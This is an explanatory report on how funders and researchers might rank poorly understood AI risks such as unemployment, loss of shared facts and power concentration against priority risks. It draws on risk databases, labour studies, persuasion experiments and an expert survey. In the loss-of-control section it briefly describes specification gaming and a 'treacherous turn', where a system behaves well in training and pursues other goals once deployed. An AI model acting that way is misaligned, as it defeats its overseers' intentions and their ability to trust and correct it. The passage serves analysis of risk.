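# Ranking poorly understood AI risks, such as social disruption, against better-known priority risks

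## What makes one AI risk better understood than another?

Governments, companies and charities cannot work on every risk from artificial intelligence (AI) at once, so they have to rank the risks, and people understand some of them much better than others. A charitable fund with $10 million to spend might have one applicant who wants to stop people from using AI to build biological weapons, and another who wants to limit social disruption, meaning large-scale damage to employment, shared knowledge, institutions or the distribution of power as AI spreads through a society. The first applicant can list the steps of an attack and identify the one that the money would block. The second has several competing accounts of how the damage would happen, and no agreed way of telling whether it has begun.

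Biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI systems are priority risks, which experts, developers or regulators already rank highest. Social disruption is a poorly understood risk because its causal path, probability or scale is unknown or disputed. The fund cannot tell from these labels which grant would prevent more harm.

### Probability, severity and ambiguity

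*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) follows the Society for Risk Analysis in defining an AI risk as "the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence" related to developing or deploying AI. We can describe such a risk by how likely the occurrence is (its probability) and how bad it would be (its severity).

A "10% chance of catastrophe" means little without a severity scale, because researchers define "catastrophic" differently. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) gave their panel of experts five levels, from negligible to catastrophic. The top level meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to things like democratic norms. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter, Grey and Segerie (2025) reserve "catastrophic" for harms affecting about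 a tenth of the world's population, or some 800 million people. They place existential risks, from which humanity could never recover, in a separate category above that.

Expected harm combines the two quantities. It is the harm of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up:

expected harm = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + p₃h₃ + …

Suppose, with invented numbers, that over ten years a biological attack has a 1.9% chance of killing 1,000 people and a 0.1% chance of killing a million. Expected harm is then (0.019 × 1,000) + (0.001 × 1,000,000) = 1,019 deaths, of which 1,000 come from the less likely outcome, which nobody has observed. If the chance of that outcome were 0.2% instead of 0.1%, the total would almost double. The international risk-management standard ISO 31000, as Saeri and colleagues summarise it, nonetheless advises organisations to rank risks roughly this way and allocate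 effort in proportion.

The sum requires known probabilities, and often nobody has them. Uncertainty about the probabilities themselves is called ambiguity. Two coins show how it differs from ordinary chance. The tested coin has come up heads in half of 10,000 tosses. The bent coin is visibly lopsided, and nobody has ever tossed it.

A gambler who doesn't know which side the bend favours has no reason to prefer heads or tails, so one half is a fair probability of heads on a single toss of either the tested coin or the bent one. The probability of ten heads in a row differs greatly between them. For the tested coin, it is about 1 in 1,024. For the bent coin, if every possible chance of heads p from 0 to 1 is equally likely, it is the average of p¹⁰ over that range, which is 1/11, or about ninety times higher. A gambler can also learn from tossing the bent coin. After one head, its probability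 of heads on the next toss rises to two thirds, while the tested coin's stays at one half. A gambler who won't assume that every p is equally likely is left with a range of answers for the bent coin instead of a single number.

No AI risk has odds as well established as those of the tested coin. Saeri and colleagues warn that the probabilities in their survey summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated real-world frequencies, and this applies to weapons and cyberattacks as much as to other risks. The fund is choosing between two risks whose odds are unknown, though people have examined one more closely.

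### Four tests of understanding

Strength of knowledge means how good the evidence, models and expert agreement behind a risk estimate are. Four questions give a rough assessment of it. Has anyone described a causal path from AI to the harm, ideally as a threat model, which is a step-by-step account of how a capability could lead to that harm? Does anything measurable rise and fall with the risk? Are there precedents? Do experts who see the same evidence reach similar views?

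Cyberattacks are well understood on all four counts. Attackers follow a familiar path: they find a flaw in some software, write code that exploits it, get in, then steal or destroy. Researchers can test an AI model on a copy of a network and record how far it gets. There are many precedents, including the WannaCry attack of 2017, which disrupted hospitals across Britain. Experts disagree about how much worse AI will make the damage, but there is little dispute that attacks happen or about how they work.

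The path to harm from biological weapons is equally clear. In Grey and Segerie's account, AI removes bottlenecks, so that one motivated person could do what once took a team of specialists. This risk is already harder to measure, because a model's correct answers to laboratory questions do not show that a novice could grow and spread a pathogen. Natural pandemics show how bad the harm could get (the influenza of 1918 killed 50 to 100 million people, on Grey and Segerie's figures), but the deliberate attacks on record were small. The anthrax letters of 2001, for example, killed five people in the United States. We can therefore learn a good deal from history about severity but very little about probability, and none of these cases involved AI.

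Loss of control is a priority risk, but it does poorly on two of the tests. Grey and Segerie describe two paths to it. In specification gaming, a system satisfies the letter of its instructions but defeats their purpose. In the treacherous turn, a system behaves well in training, then pursues other goals once it is deployed and capable enough. Researchers can test for some of the ingredients, such as deception, but only an argument connects a test score to a disaster, since no AI system has ever taken lasting power away from people. Grey and Segerie point out that small failures of the same general type occur in current systems, but these failures don't provide a base rate for the large version. Opinions on its probability therefore vary very widely. Part of the variation comes from where people start, since some begin near even odds and others near zero. Both groups want reasons to move,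 and the evidence is too thin to bring them together.

Mass unemployment shows almost the opposite pattern. Statistical offices in many countries publish the unemployment rate every month, so it is measured better than any of the priority risks. But the rate doesn't show whether AI caused a change in it, so this risk passes only half of the test of measurement. Mass unemployment also has a precedent, though not one that involved automation on this scale. In 1933, during the Great Depression, about a quarter of the American workforce had no job. It is easy to describe how AI could lead to the same outcome (AI does the work more cheaply, so employers stop hiring people). However, the risk fails the test of agreement because economists dispute whether new jobs would replace the old ones, as they mostly have after earlier machines.

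Loss of shared reality is the least understood of these risks, and sources differ even on how it would happen. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, in *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, describes personalised misinformation that locks each person into a bubble of agreeable content, which weakens social cohesion and politics. Grey and Segerie describe a flood of AI-generated material that makes truth hard to tell from fiction. A remedy for one of these mechanisms might do nothing about the other. Surveys of trust in news or government measure something related, but there is no accepted index of how much reality a society shares. Wartime propaganda is only a loose precedent.

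A risk's place on the priority list is a poor guide to how well people understand it. Biological weapons and loss of control are priority risks and unemployment is not, yet unemployment has a better measure than biological weapons and more precedent than loss of control.

### Poor understanding is not low probability

The probability of a poorly understood risk may be high, low or anywhere in between, because how well a risk is understood is separate from how likely it is. For example, a collision this century with an asteroid ten kilometres across is extremely improbable, and astronomers understand that risk very well.

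A list of the most worrying AI risks may include several that are merely the hardest to analyse. Someone who first hears of a frightening possibility might give it a 10% chance and, without contradiction, expect that closer study would probably lower that figure. If study has a nine in ten chance of lowering it to 1% and a one in ten chance of raising it to 91%, the average is still 10% (0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 91%). The figure therefore usually falls for risks that people can study, but stays at 10% for those they can't. Worrying about an unstudied risk is still not irrational, because in this example there is a one in ten chance that study would raise the figure to 91%.

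How well a risk is understood is separate from how fast it unfolds. Some social disruption would be an accumulative risk, meaning that its harm builds up from many small changes rather than one event, and gradual harm is often hard to trace to a cause. But sea level rise is also gradual, and scientists measure and model it well, whereas a sudden seizure of control by an AI system would be fast and is poorly understood. Poor understanding also doesn't mean that a risk is mild. If a fund leaves the severity column blank for social disruption and then adds up the columns, it is in effect scoring the severity as zero.

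All of this applies only to risks that somebody has identified. Nobody can apply the four tests to an unforeseen risk, ask an expert about it, or fund research on it.

### How evenly the existing lists cover the risks

The AI Risk Repository, a database built by Slattery and colleagues, collects AI risks that others have named. Its March 2026 version holds 1,725 entries from 74 frameworks, which are lists and classifications of AI risks by academics, companies and public bodies. The team began with a search that returned 17,288 records and later added documents that experts recommended. They copied out each risk in its original wording, then sorted 1,506 of the entries into 24 kinds. The other entries were too vague or did not meet the team's definition of a risk.

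For each entry, the team also recorded whether the harm is attributed to people or AI systems, and whether it is an expected result of pursuing a goal. The figures below are for the kinds of risk relevant to the fund's choice.

| Kind of risk | Frameworks that include it | Entries that blame people / AI / both or unclear | Entries that leave intent unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 60% | 76% / 14% / 10% | 13% |
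| AI pursuing its own goals | 49% | 8% / 74% / 18% | 34% |
| Inequality and worse employment | 44% | 46% / 33% / 20% | 43% |
| Centralisation of power | 41% | 69% / 6% / 25% | 31% |
| Loss of consensus reality | 16% | 23% / 36% / 41% | 59% |
| Multi-agent risks | 7% | 6% / 66% / 28% | 28% |

AI welfare, the possibility that people will mistreat AI systems capable of suffering, is covered least often, in 3% of the frameworks. The median framework covers 8 of the 24 kinds of risk and the fullest covers 20, so anyone who ranks risks from a single framework will usually leave out most kinds.

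The right-hand columns are relevant to the tests of causal path and agreement. Three quarters of the entries on weapons and cyberattacks describe a person doing harm on purpose. The entries on loss of consensus reality are divided between those that attribute the risk to people, those that attribute it to AI systems and those that attribute it clearly to neither, and most of them leave intent unclear. Slattery and colleagues suggest that where attributions are this mixed, as they also are for loss of human agency, the literature may be more contested or the risks themselves more complex. The contrast is somewhat weaker than it looks, because the Repository defines the weapons category as the *use* of AI to develop weapons or do mass harm, so human intent is close to being part of the definition. Loss of consensus reality also accounts for only about 1% of the entries, so a few entries can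 shift its percentages noticeably. And the table combines biological weapons and computer intrusions in a single row, although they do unequally well on the tests.

Low coverage of a risk in the AI Risk Repository does not prove that it has been little researched. Slattery and colleagues left out documents that deal with only one category of risk, so an economist's study of automation or a biologist's study of pathogens would not be counted. The coverage figures reflect which risks people think to include in a general list. The Repository also does not record how likely or severe each risk is, which Slattery and colleagues leave to future work.

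Government documents show a similar slant. The MIT AI Risk Initiative used a language model to rate how well about 1,000 of them, mostly American and many only proposals, covered different AI risks. Security flaws and privacy were among the best covered, while centralisation of power and the economic devaluation of human work were among the least. The group suggests that this may reflect how mature each topic is or how neatly it fits existing legal concepts, and it cautions that the model tended to overrate coverage where there was little.

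### A boundary that moves

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's catalogue of AI risks grew from about 770 entries, drawn from 43 frameworks, in August 2024 to over 1,700 by December 2025 (*Repository Update*, 2025). Most of the new entries reword known risks. The entries fell into 23 categories in December 2024 (MIT AI Risk Initiative, *Repository Updates*, 2024), and there are 24 now. The categories are broad and the coders tried to fit new entries into them, so this count may miss a few new risks.

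The law firm Burges Salmon noted in *MIT living AI Risk Repository* that the Repository had added multi-agent risks, the harms that arise when AI systems interact with one another. In an example from Slattery and colleagues, some driving models were trained on American customs for making way for emergency vehicles and others on Indian customs. When put together, they blocked traffic in 77.5% of scenarios, even though all of them had been trained to clear a path. Researchers had written about multi-agent risks before the Repository gave them a heading, but anyone who used the earlier list as a checklist would have missed them.

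Understanding of loss of control has advanced further. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, wrote in *The Precipice* (2020), his survey of threats to humanity's future, that AI was "the most speculative case for a major risk in this book", but he ranked it above engineered pandemics, nuclear war and climate change as the greatest risk. The case then rested on analogies, abstract argument and the behaviour of programs that played video games, while climate researchers had working models and records of past temperature changes. A fund that backed only well-evidenced risks would not have supported work on it. Six years later, about half of the Repository's frameworks include AI systems that pursue their own goals, and loss of control is now one of the priority risks. Researchers can describe the causal paths in more detail and look for early signs of them in working systems, although large-scale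 loss of control still has no precedent.

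## How could AI disrupt a society, and how strong is the evidence?

Researchers have described step by step how AI could disrupt a society, as they did earlier for loss of control. They describe four main paths: jobs disappear faster than workers can move to new ones, people lose a shared record of facts, wealth and power become concentrated in a few hands, and governments and companies stop answering to people they no longer need. Each path begins with something researchers can study today, such as hiring or persuasion, and ends with a much larger change that nobody has observed.

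### Jobs

Automation is most dangerous when it displaces workers faster than they can find other jobs. In a hypothetical example, if automation displaced 1% of workers each year and each took two years to find new work, about 2% of the workforce would be between jobs at any time. If it displaced 5% a year, about 10% would be between jobs, even though every displaced worker would eventually find one. The search would probably also take longer, since more people would be competing for the same openings.

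Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving, and workers moved into jobs that the machines couldn't do. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI may be different because it could compete with people in nearly every kind of thinking work, including the jobs that displaced workers would otherwise move into. Training a person takes years, but a company can copy a trained AI system for the cost of the computing. Kulveit and colleagues also expect people and firms to invest less in skills that they think AI will soon have, which would leave workers even less able to change jobs. In the paper's simplified model, wages rise while automation is partial and collapse before it is complete, so rising wages would not show that workers are safe.

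Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, looked for early signs that AI is displacing workers in the records of ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. They followed firms that together had between 3.5 and 5 million employees from January 2021 to June 2026, and sorted occupations into five groups by how easily a language model could automate their tasks. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. In the other three groups it grew by about 10%. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). By the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025.

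Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and a little over half of them had exposed jobs, so an 11% fall in those jobs is well under 1% of all employment. The fall happened because employers hired fewer young people; departures did not rise. It was mainly in occupations where people use AI to do the work for them, while employment was flat or rising in occupations where people use it to help them work.

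Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap, and some of their own checks weaken that reading. When they adjusted for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations halved, from 18 percentage points to 9. Something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, may have hurt educated young people. Or AI may have hurt them because it is best at the textbook knowledge that new graduates have just acquired. Exposed occupations also boomed early in the pandemic. They have lost roughly 30 points relative to the least exposed since mid-2020, but about 13 of those points only reversed the boom. A national survey shows a gap of about 2 points between 2022 and 2024, statistically indistinguishable from zero, compared with 13 in the payroll data.

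Remote work is the main rival explanation, because the jobs most exposed to AI are often jobs that can be done from home. New employees need more supervision than experienced ones and learn by working alongside senior colleagues (The Irish Times, 2026), and both are harder at a distance. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) compared the two explanations using 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. When remote work and AI exposure were included in the same model, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

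The timing also fits poorly with the AI explanation. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out that junior hiring began its relative decline in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. In a study summarised by Temple University (2026), the economist Joshua Mask found that new workers in occupations exposed to remote work earn less than others, but he found no consistent harm from exposure to AI.

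Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated Lambert and Schindler's analysis as closely as they could on the payroll data, and AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires. Their own main result shrinks only from 18 points to 15 after adjusting for remote work, and it also appears in jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. They suspect that the two studies disagree because Lambert and Schindler used different data, drawn from online professional profiles and job advertisements. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, reports that other researchers have found similar declines in the hiring of young, exposed workers in the United States and Britain. Prospects have clearly worsened for young people entering these occupations, but AI could account for most of the damage or very little of it.

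Wu found in September 2026 that graduate unemployment had not spiked, which is compatible with either explanation. A graduate who fails to find work as a programmer and takes a job in a shop counts as employed. In the payroll sample, growth in less exposed jobs offset most of the losses, so total employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by only about 2%. Mass unemployment would require many displaced workers to be unable to find other jobs, and the evidence so far doesn't show that. Researchers have started to ask who would struggle most if it happened. Brookings, a Washington think tank, cites Manning and Aguirre (2026) on which groups and places could best adapt to job losses.

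### Shared facts

Grey and Segerie describe a flood of AI-generated material. If the newspapers, courts and universities that used to check facts could not keep up with it, a society could lose its shared factual record. Kasirzadeh (2024) adds in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that private messages also become unreliable once a fake can pass for a note from a friend. Eventually people would disagree about what happened as well as what to do, and a vote or a court ruling would settle much less than it used to. Kulveit and colleagues point out that societies learned only slowly to recognise spam and crude propaganda, and that AI could produce new kinds of manipulation faster than people learn to spot them.

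Nobody has measured this whole sequence, but experiments provide good evidence on whether AI can change people's minds. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or AI persuader, then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions 8.3 points further than a chat about an unrelated subject did, and AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

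The advantage seems to come from volume. AI replied almost instantly, with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how far opinions moved, whether or not the claims were true. Participants were also very bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt that their partner had made things up. This failure to notice falsehoods matters more for the loss of shared facts than AI's victory over the debaters does.

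In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

Most of the effect wore off. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the shift produced by AI had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the shift produced by humans. Four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

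These experiments show that AI can change opinions in a single conversation, typically about 14 minutes long, with someone who has agreed to take part in a study. Voters are unlikely to give a campaign's chatbot that much attention, and if several campaigns use AI, their effects may partly cancel out. Even strong and lasting persuasion would not necessarily divide people over the facts, because their beliefs might become more alike if most of them consulted the same few chatbots. Hackenburg and colleagues also acknowledge that people could end up better informed if the AI is more accurate than the campaigning it replaces.

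### Power

If people came to agree because they all consulted the same few systems, whoever controlled those systems would have a great deal of power. Hackenburg and colleagues describe two ways persuasive AI could concentrate influence. If only rich companies, campaigns and governments can obtain the best systems, they gain an advantage over everyone else. If everyone can obtain them, the AI developers gain instead, because they decide which positions their models will promote. Persuasive AI could also spread influence more widely, since cheap persuasion would help small charities and activists compete with richer rivals.

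Income is another route to power. About 60% of American GDP goes to pay for labour, and Kulveit and colleagues note that this share has been stable for over a century. If AI does the work instead, most of that income will go to the owners of AI systems and other capital. They can spend some of it on lobbying and advertising to obtain laws that favour them and increase their income further. The tobacco industry did this for decades, although it never had a large share of national income.

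Jedlička (2026) writes in *Why do we need social singularity?* that seven large American technology companies and a handful of others, backed by investors and government agencies, already control leading AI research. But this doesn't show how much power the companies have over laws or elections, and there is no agreed way to measure that. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of GDP that goes to AI rather than to labour or other capital, and the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, but these measures are only proposals so far. The most striking number in this literature is hypothetical, from a scenario for 2040 in which Kasirzadeh imagines the richest 0.1% controlling over 70% of the world's wealth.

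This path has a plausible mechanism and some partial precedents, but almost no direct measurements. The evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence on hiring or persuasion.

### Gradual disempowerment

In the scenario that Kulveit and colleagues call gradual disempowerment, even the owners of AI companies could lose control. Their argument starts from the idea that institutions serve people partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but also because governments and companies need people. They suspect that this need matters more, though it is less visible. A company needs workers, and customers with wages to spend. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and even a dictator has to keep the police on his side.

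AI could remove this need in stages. Companies hand work, and later decisions, over to AI because competitors that do so are cheaper and faster. As wages shrink, the government collects more of its revenue from AI profits and less from citizens, so it has less to lose by neglecting them. It automates the police and the army, whose human members could once have refused to fire on a crowd. Elections continue, but politicians rely on AI to advise them on which laws to pass and even on what the law is. In the extreme version, people can't afford land, energy or food because AI systems outcompete them for the resources. This could all happen without any AI system rebelling, and each one may be doing what its operator asked.

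Some obvious remedies could backfire. Taxing AI profits to pay everyone an income would reduce poverty, but it would also leave people dependent on a state that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

Their best historical evidence comes from rentier states, whose governments live on oil or similar income and have less need to tax their citizens or listen to them. They also credit the need for educated workers and motivated soldiers with spreading schooling and political rights. These cases support one step in the argument, that where a state gets its resources affects whom it serves. Norway is an exception. It has a lot of oil and a responsive government, perhaps because it was a democracy before it found the oil. Democracies that grow rich on AI might resemble Norway more than an oil monarchy.

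Gradual disempowerment would also be hard to detect early. In the milder version that Kulveit and colleagues describe, the economy grows quickly, crime falls and public services improve, as we would also expect if AI made everyone better off. A long decline in labour's share of GDP would be stronger evidence, because they expect that share to fall towards zero. Even then, researchers would have to rule out other causes, and people could still be voting governments out of office.

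### Decisive and accumulative catastrophe

People usually picture an AI catastrophe as a single disaster. Kasirzadeh calls this a decisive catastrophe, which is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent system seizing the world's resources, that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller harms weaken a society's ability to absorb and recover from further harm, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. These harms come from many different AI systems in different parts of the society, and each makes the others worse.

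In her example, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, deepfakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible, and people live under constant surveillance. An AI-driven cyberattack then blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets collapse and riots break out. People who have learned to distrust everything they read obstruct efforts to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

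The trigger in this story is a cyberattack, which is a priority risk. A healthier society might have restored the power and recovered. If Kasirzadeh is right, social disruption makes other disasters more severe, and an organisation that scores cyberattacks and social disruption separately will miss the harm that comes from their combination.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and gives Covid-19 as an example of a local crisis that became global. The pandemic is a mixed example, though, because it disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide within months but most of them recovered.

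Jedlička criticises the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues because feedback in them only ever makes the damage worse. He finds it implausible that a society would slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition, and he expects organised resistance and open conflict to change its course. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, but they think companies would use their growing wealth to weaken it. Jedlička thinks the worst disruption might instead come from people reacting to advanced AI that they expect but that hasn't arrived, much as a rumour of bankruptcy can cause a run on a sound bank.

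### Why this evidence does not give a probability

Even if we knew that mass unemployment and the loss of shared facts each had a 10% chance of happening by 2045, we wouldn't know the chance of both happening. It would be 1% if the two were unrelated, 10% if each always caused the other, and zero if each prevented the other. The four paths are connected in many ways. For example, lost wages weaken workers politically, and concentrated wealth pays for persuasion. Nobody has measured how strong these connections are.

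It is hard to isolate the effect of AI even on a single path. Economists have hundreds of millions of records on hiring and still disagree about whether AI or remote work explains the decline in junior jobs. Trust in institutions and the political influence of the rich also change for many reasons besides AI, and they are much harder to measure than jobs.

A forecast also needs a definite event. We could check whether a country's unemployment passed 20% by 2035, but it is less clear how we would check whether its institutions were no longer accountable to people. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as caused by many AI systems, with no single defining event. Kasirzadeh's account depends on critical thresholds, but she leaves setting them to other research.

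Early signs can still change an estimate, though usually not by much. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the employment gap among young workers had a 60% chance of appearing if mass unemployment is coming and a 40% chance if it isn't, because remote work could also have produced it. Someone who thought mass unemployment was 5% likely should then move to about 7%, and someone who thought it was 30% likely should move to about 39%. The evidence raises both estimates but does little to resolve their disagreement.

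### Will institutions have time to adapt?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect the effects of AI to arrive slowly enough for societies to handle them. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing useful products, and the adoption of those products by people and organisations. Invention can be very fast while adoption takes decades, because adoption depends on how quickly people change their habits, companies reorganise and regulators write new rules.

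Narayanan and Kapoor cite electricity as one precedent. For almost 40 years after the first power stations opened, factories gained little from it, because owners at first just replaced a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came when they redesigned the factory floor and the work around electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to require the same kind of reorganisation, and to spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine. They also think headline adoption figures are misleading. By August 2024, about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

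On this view, AI takes over jobs a few tasks at a time, and people spend more of their working day supervising it. In the invented example of displaced workers, the rate would stay closer to 1% a year than 5%. Schools, courts, legislatures and the opposition movements that Jedlička expects would have time to respond. The payroll data are consistent with this so far, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no economy-wide job losses three and a half years after ChatGPT's release.

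The usual reply is that AI could spread much faster than electricity did, since an office with computers needs no new wiring to use it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite surveys in which nearly half of American workers use AI, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week. Offices may already have done part of the reorganisation too. Forked Lightning argues that remote work split junior jobs into separate tasks and put routine office work into a form that machines can read. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also mention research suggesting that firms which adopted remote work were later more likely to adopt generative AI. In that case, the decline in junior hiring could be due to remote work and AI together, not just to one or the other.

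These figures measure how many people use AI, so Narayanan and Kapoor could still be right that those people do little of their work with it. But some of the harm could come before people use AI for much of their work. An employer can stop hiring trainees because it expects AI to do their work in a few years, and a political campaign can use a persuasive chatbot without changing how it is organised.

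Slow adoption also protects less against gradual disempowerment, which could take decades anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on institutions to notice and correct problems, whereas Kulveit and colleagues worry that those institutions will lose their reasons to do so. Neither side can settle this with current data.

The disagreement about jobs should be easier to resolve. For workers aged 26 to 30, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate a gap of 5 to 7 points between the most and least exposed occupations, depending on the sample, and the lower figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The view that labour markets can adapt in time will gain support if young people who missed out on a first job catch up as they get older. It will be much harder to defend if the gap persists into their thirties and starts to appear among experienced workers.

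## How have experts ranked these risks side by side?

When a probability can't be calculated from data, researchers can ask experts to estimate it. Saeri and colleagues, at MIT and the University of Queensland, did this for 24 AI risks in a study published in June 2026. Earlier surveys had mostly asked about AI as a whole. This one used the same scale and five-year period for each risk, so we can compare experts' views of weapons and cyberattacks with their views of unemployment or the centralisation of power.

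### How the survey worked

Saeri and colleagues recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for a Delphi study, a survey with several anonymous rounds in which experts can revise their answers after seeing one another's answers and reasons. Experts needed either two years of relevant work, for example at an AI laboratory or a government agency, or at least three substantial research contributions. The rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three. Between rounds, the researchers sent out charts of the ratings and the experts' written comments. Anonymity makes it harder for a well-known expert to sway the group, and repeated rounds let people correct their answers if they misread a definition.

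Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about. For each one, they spread 100 points over five levels of severity to show how likely they thought each level of harm was by September 2030. Someone who put 20 points on the top level gave the risk a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. The experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations carry on as they are, with no new safeguards against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

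The levels cover ten areas of harm. In shortened form, three of the areas look like this:

| Level | Deaths and injuries | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities at most |
| Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
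| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | Over $100 billion | Global democratic collapse |

A loss of $50 billion doesn't fit any of these levels. The researchers first set the catastrophic threshold at $10 billion, then raised it after a pilot test because some risks already cause more damage than that in a year. A separate problem is whether a million deaths and the collapse of democracy belong on the same level.

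### The top of the list is close to a tie

Under business as usual, experts gave these five risks the highest mean severity on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). "Dangerous capabilities" means AI systems can do things that could cause mass harm, such as deceiving people or designing weapons. "Competitive dynamics" means a race between companies or states that leads them to release unsafe systems.

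| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% |

The order within this group is not established. Each interval shows roughly how far the average might have moved if the researchers had drawn a different set of similar experts, and all five intervals include 17.5%. Two risks can still differ when their intervals overlap. If we treat the raters of each risk as a separate group, the gap of 8.7 points between dangerous capabilities and false information has a margin of error of about 6.6 points, so these experts probably consider false information less likely to cause a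 catastrophe. The gaps between the other four risks are all smaller than their margins of error. None of these intervals accounts for the possibility that the experts as a group are wrong.

The mean severities are even closer, with a gap of 0.05 between the top and bottom of the table. If an expert moves 5 of the 100 points up by one level, the mean rises by the same amount.

The two measures also rank the risks differently. Competitive dynamics ties for first on mean severity but comes fourth on the chance of catastrophe. Users of MIT's *AI Priority Risk View*, an online display of the ratings, can sort the risks by either measure, or by how much mitigation helps. Mean severity is less informative about expected harm than the chance of catastrophe, because a step from severe to catastrophic counts the same as a step from negligible to minor. Suppose risk A is equally likely to be substantial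 or severe, while risk B is equally likely to be minor, substantial, severe or catastrophic. Both have a mean severity of 3.5. If a substantial outcome kills 50 people, a severe one 10,000 and a catastrophic one 2 million, the expected toll is about 5,000 deaths for A and 500,000 for B.

Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining these figures into an overall chance of catastrophe, because they never asked for a joint probability. If the 18 risks were unrelated and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%, but the risks share causes and could occur together. Saeri and colleagues also chose the 10% threshold only for convenience in comparing risks, and a slightly different severity scale could have moved some risks across it.

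### What the experts had in mind

The 21% chance of catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks covers much more than engineered pandemics and equally deadly events. A loss of $100 billion over five years, or $20 billion a year, also counts, and one member of the panel wrote that cyberattacks involving AI already cost the world far more than this. A comment on AI-assisted scams made the same point. On that reading, the catastrophe was under way before the survey began and the right answer was close to 100%. An expert who pictured a single attack that kills a million people would have given a much lower figure. The average of 21% may therefore combine answers to two different questions.

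Power centralisation has the same problem. One expert's example of a severe outcome was large AI companies squeezing out promising start-ups, whose investors lose between $100 million and $10 billion. Another expert, explaining their choice of top concerns, imagined the three largest AI companies selling personal data to a government that uses it for surveillance. Investment losses and government surveillance are different kinds of harm, and a fund trying to prevent them would support quite different projects. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have had different causal pathways in mind for the same risk.

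Another member of the panel asked whether experts should count all harm that AI contributes to, or only the harm beyond what would have happened without it. The expert gave the example of a statistical formula for estimating kidney function that works less well for some groups of patients, who then miss out on transplants. Some of them die waiting. But if the alternative is an expensive blood test that their insurance doesn't cover, as it might be, it is unclear how many of the deaths to blame on the formula.

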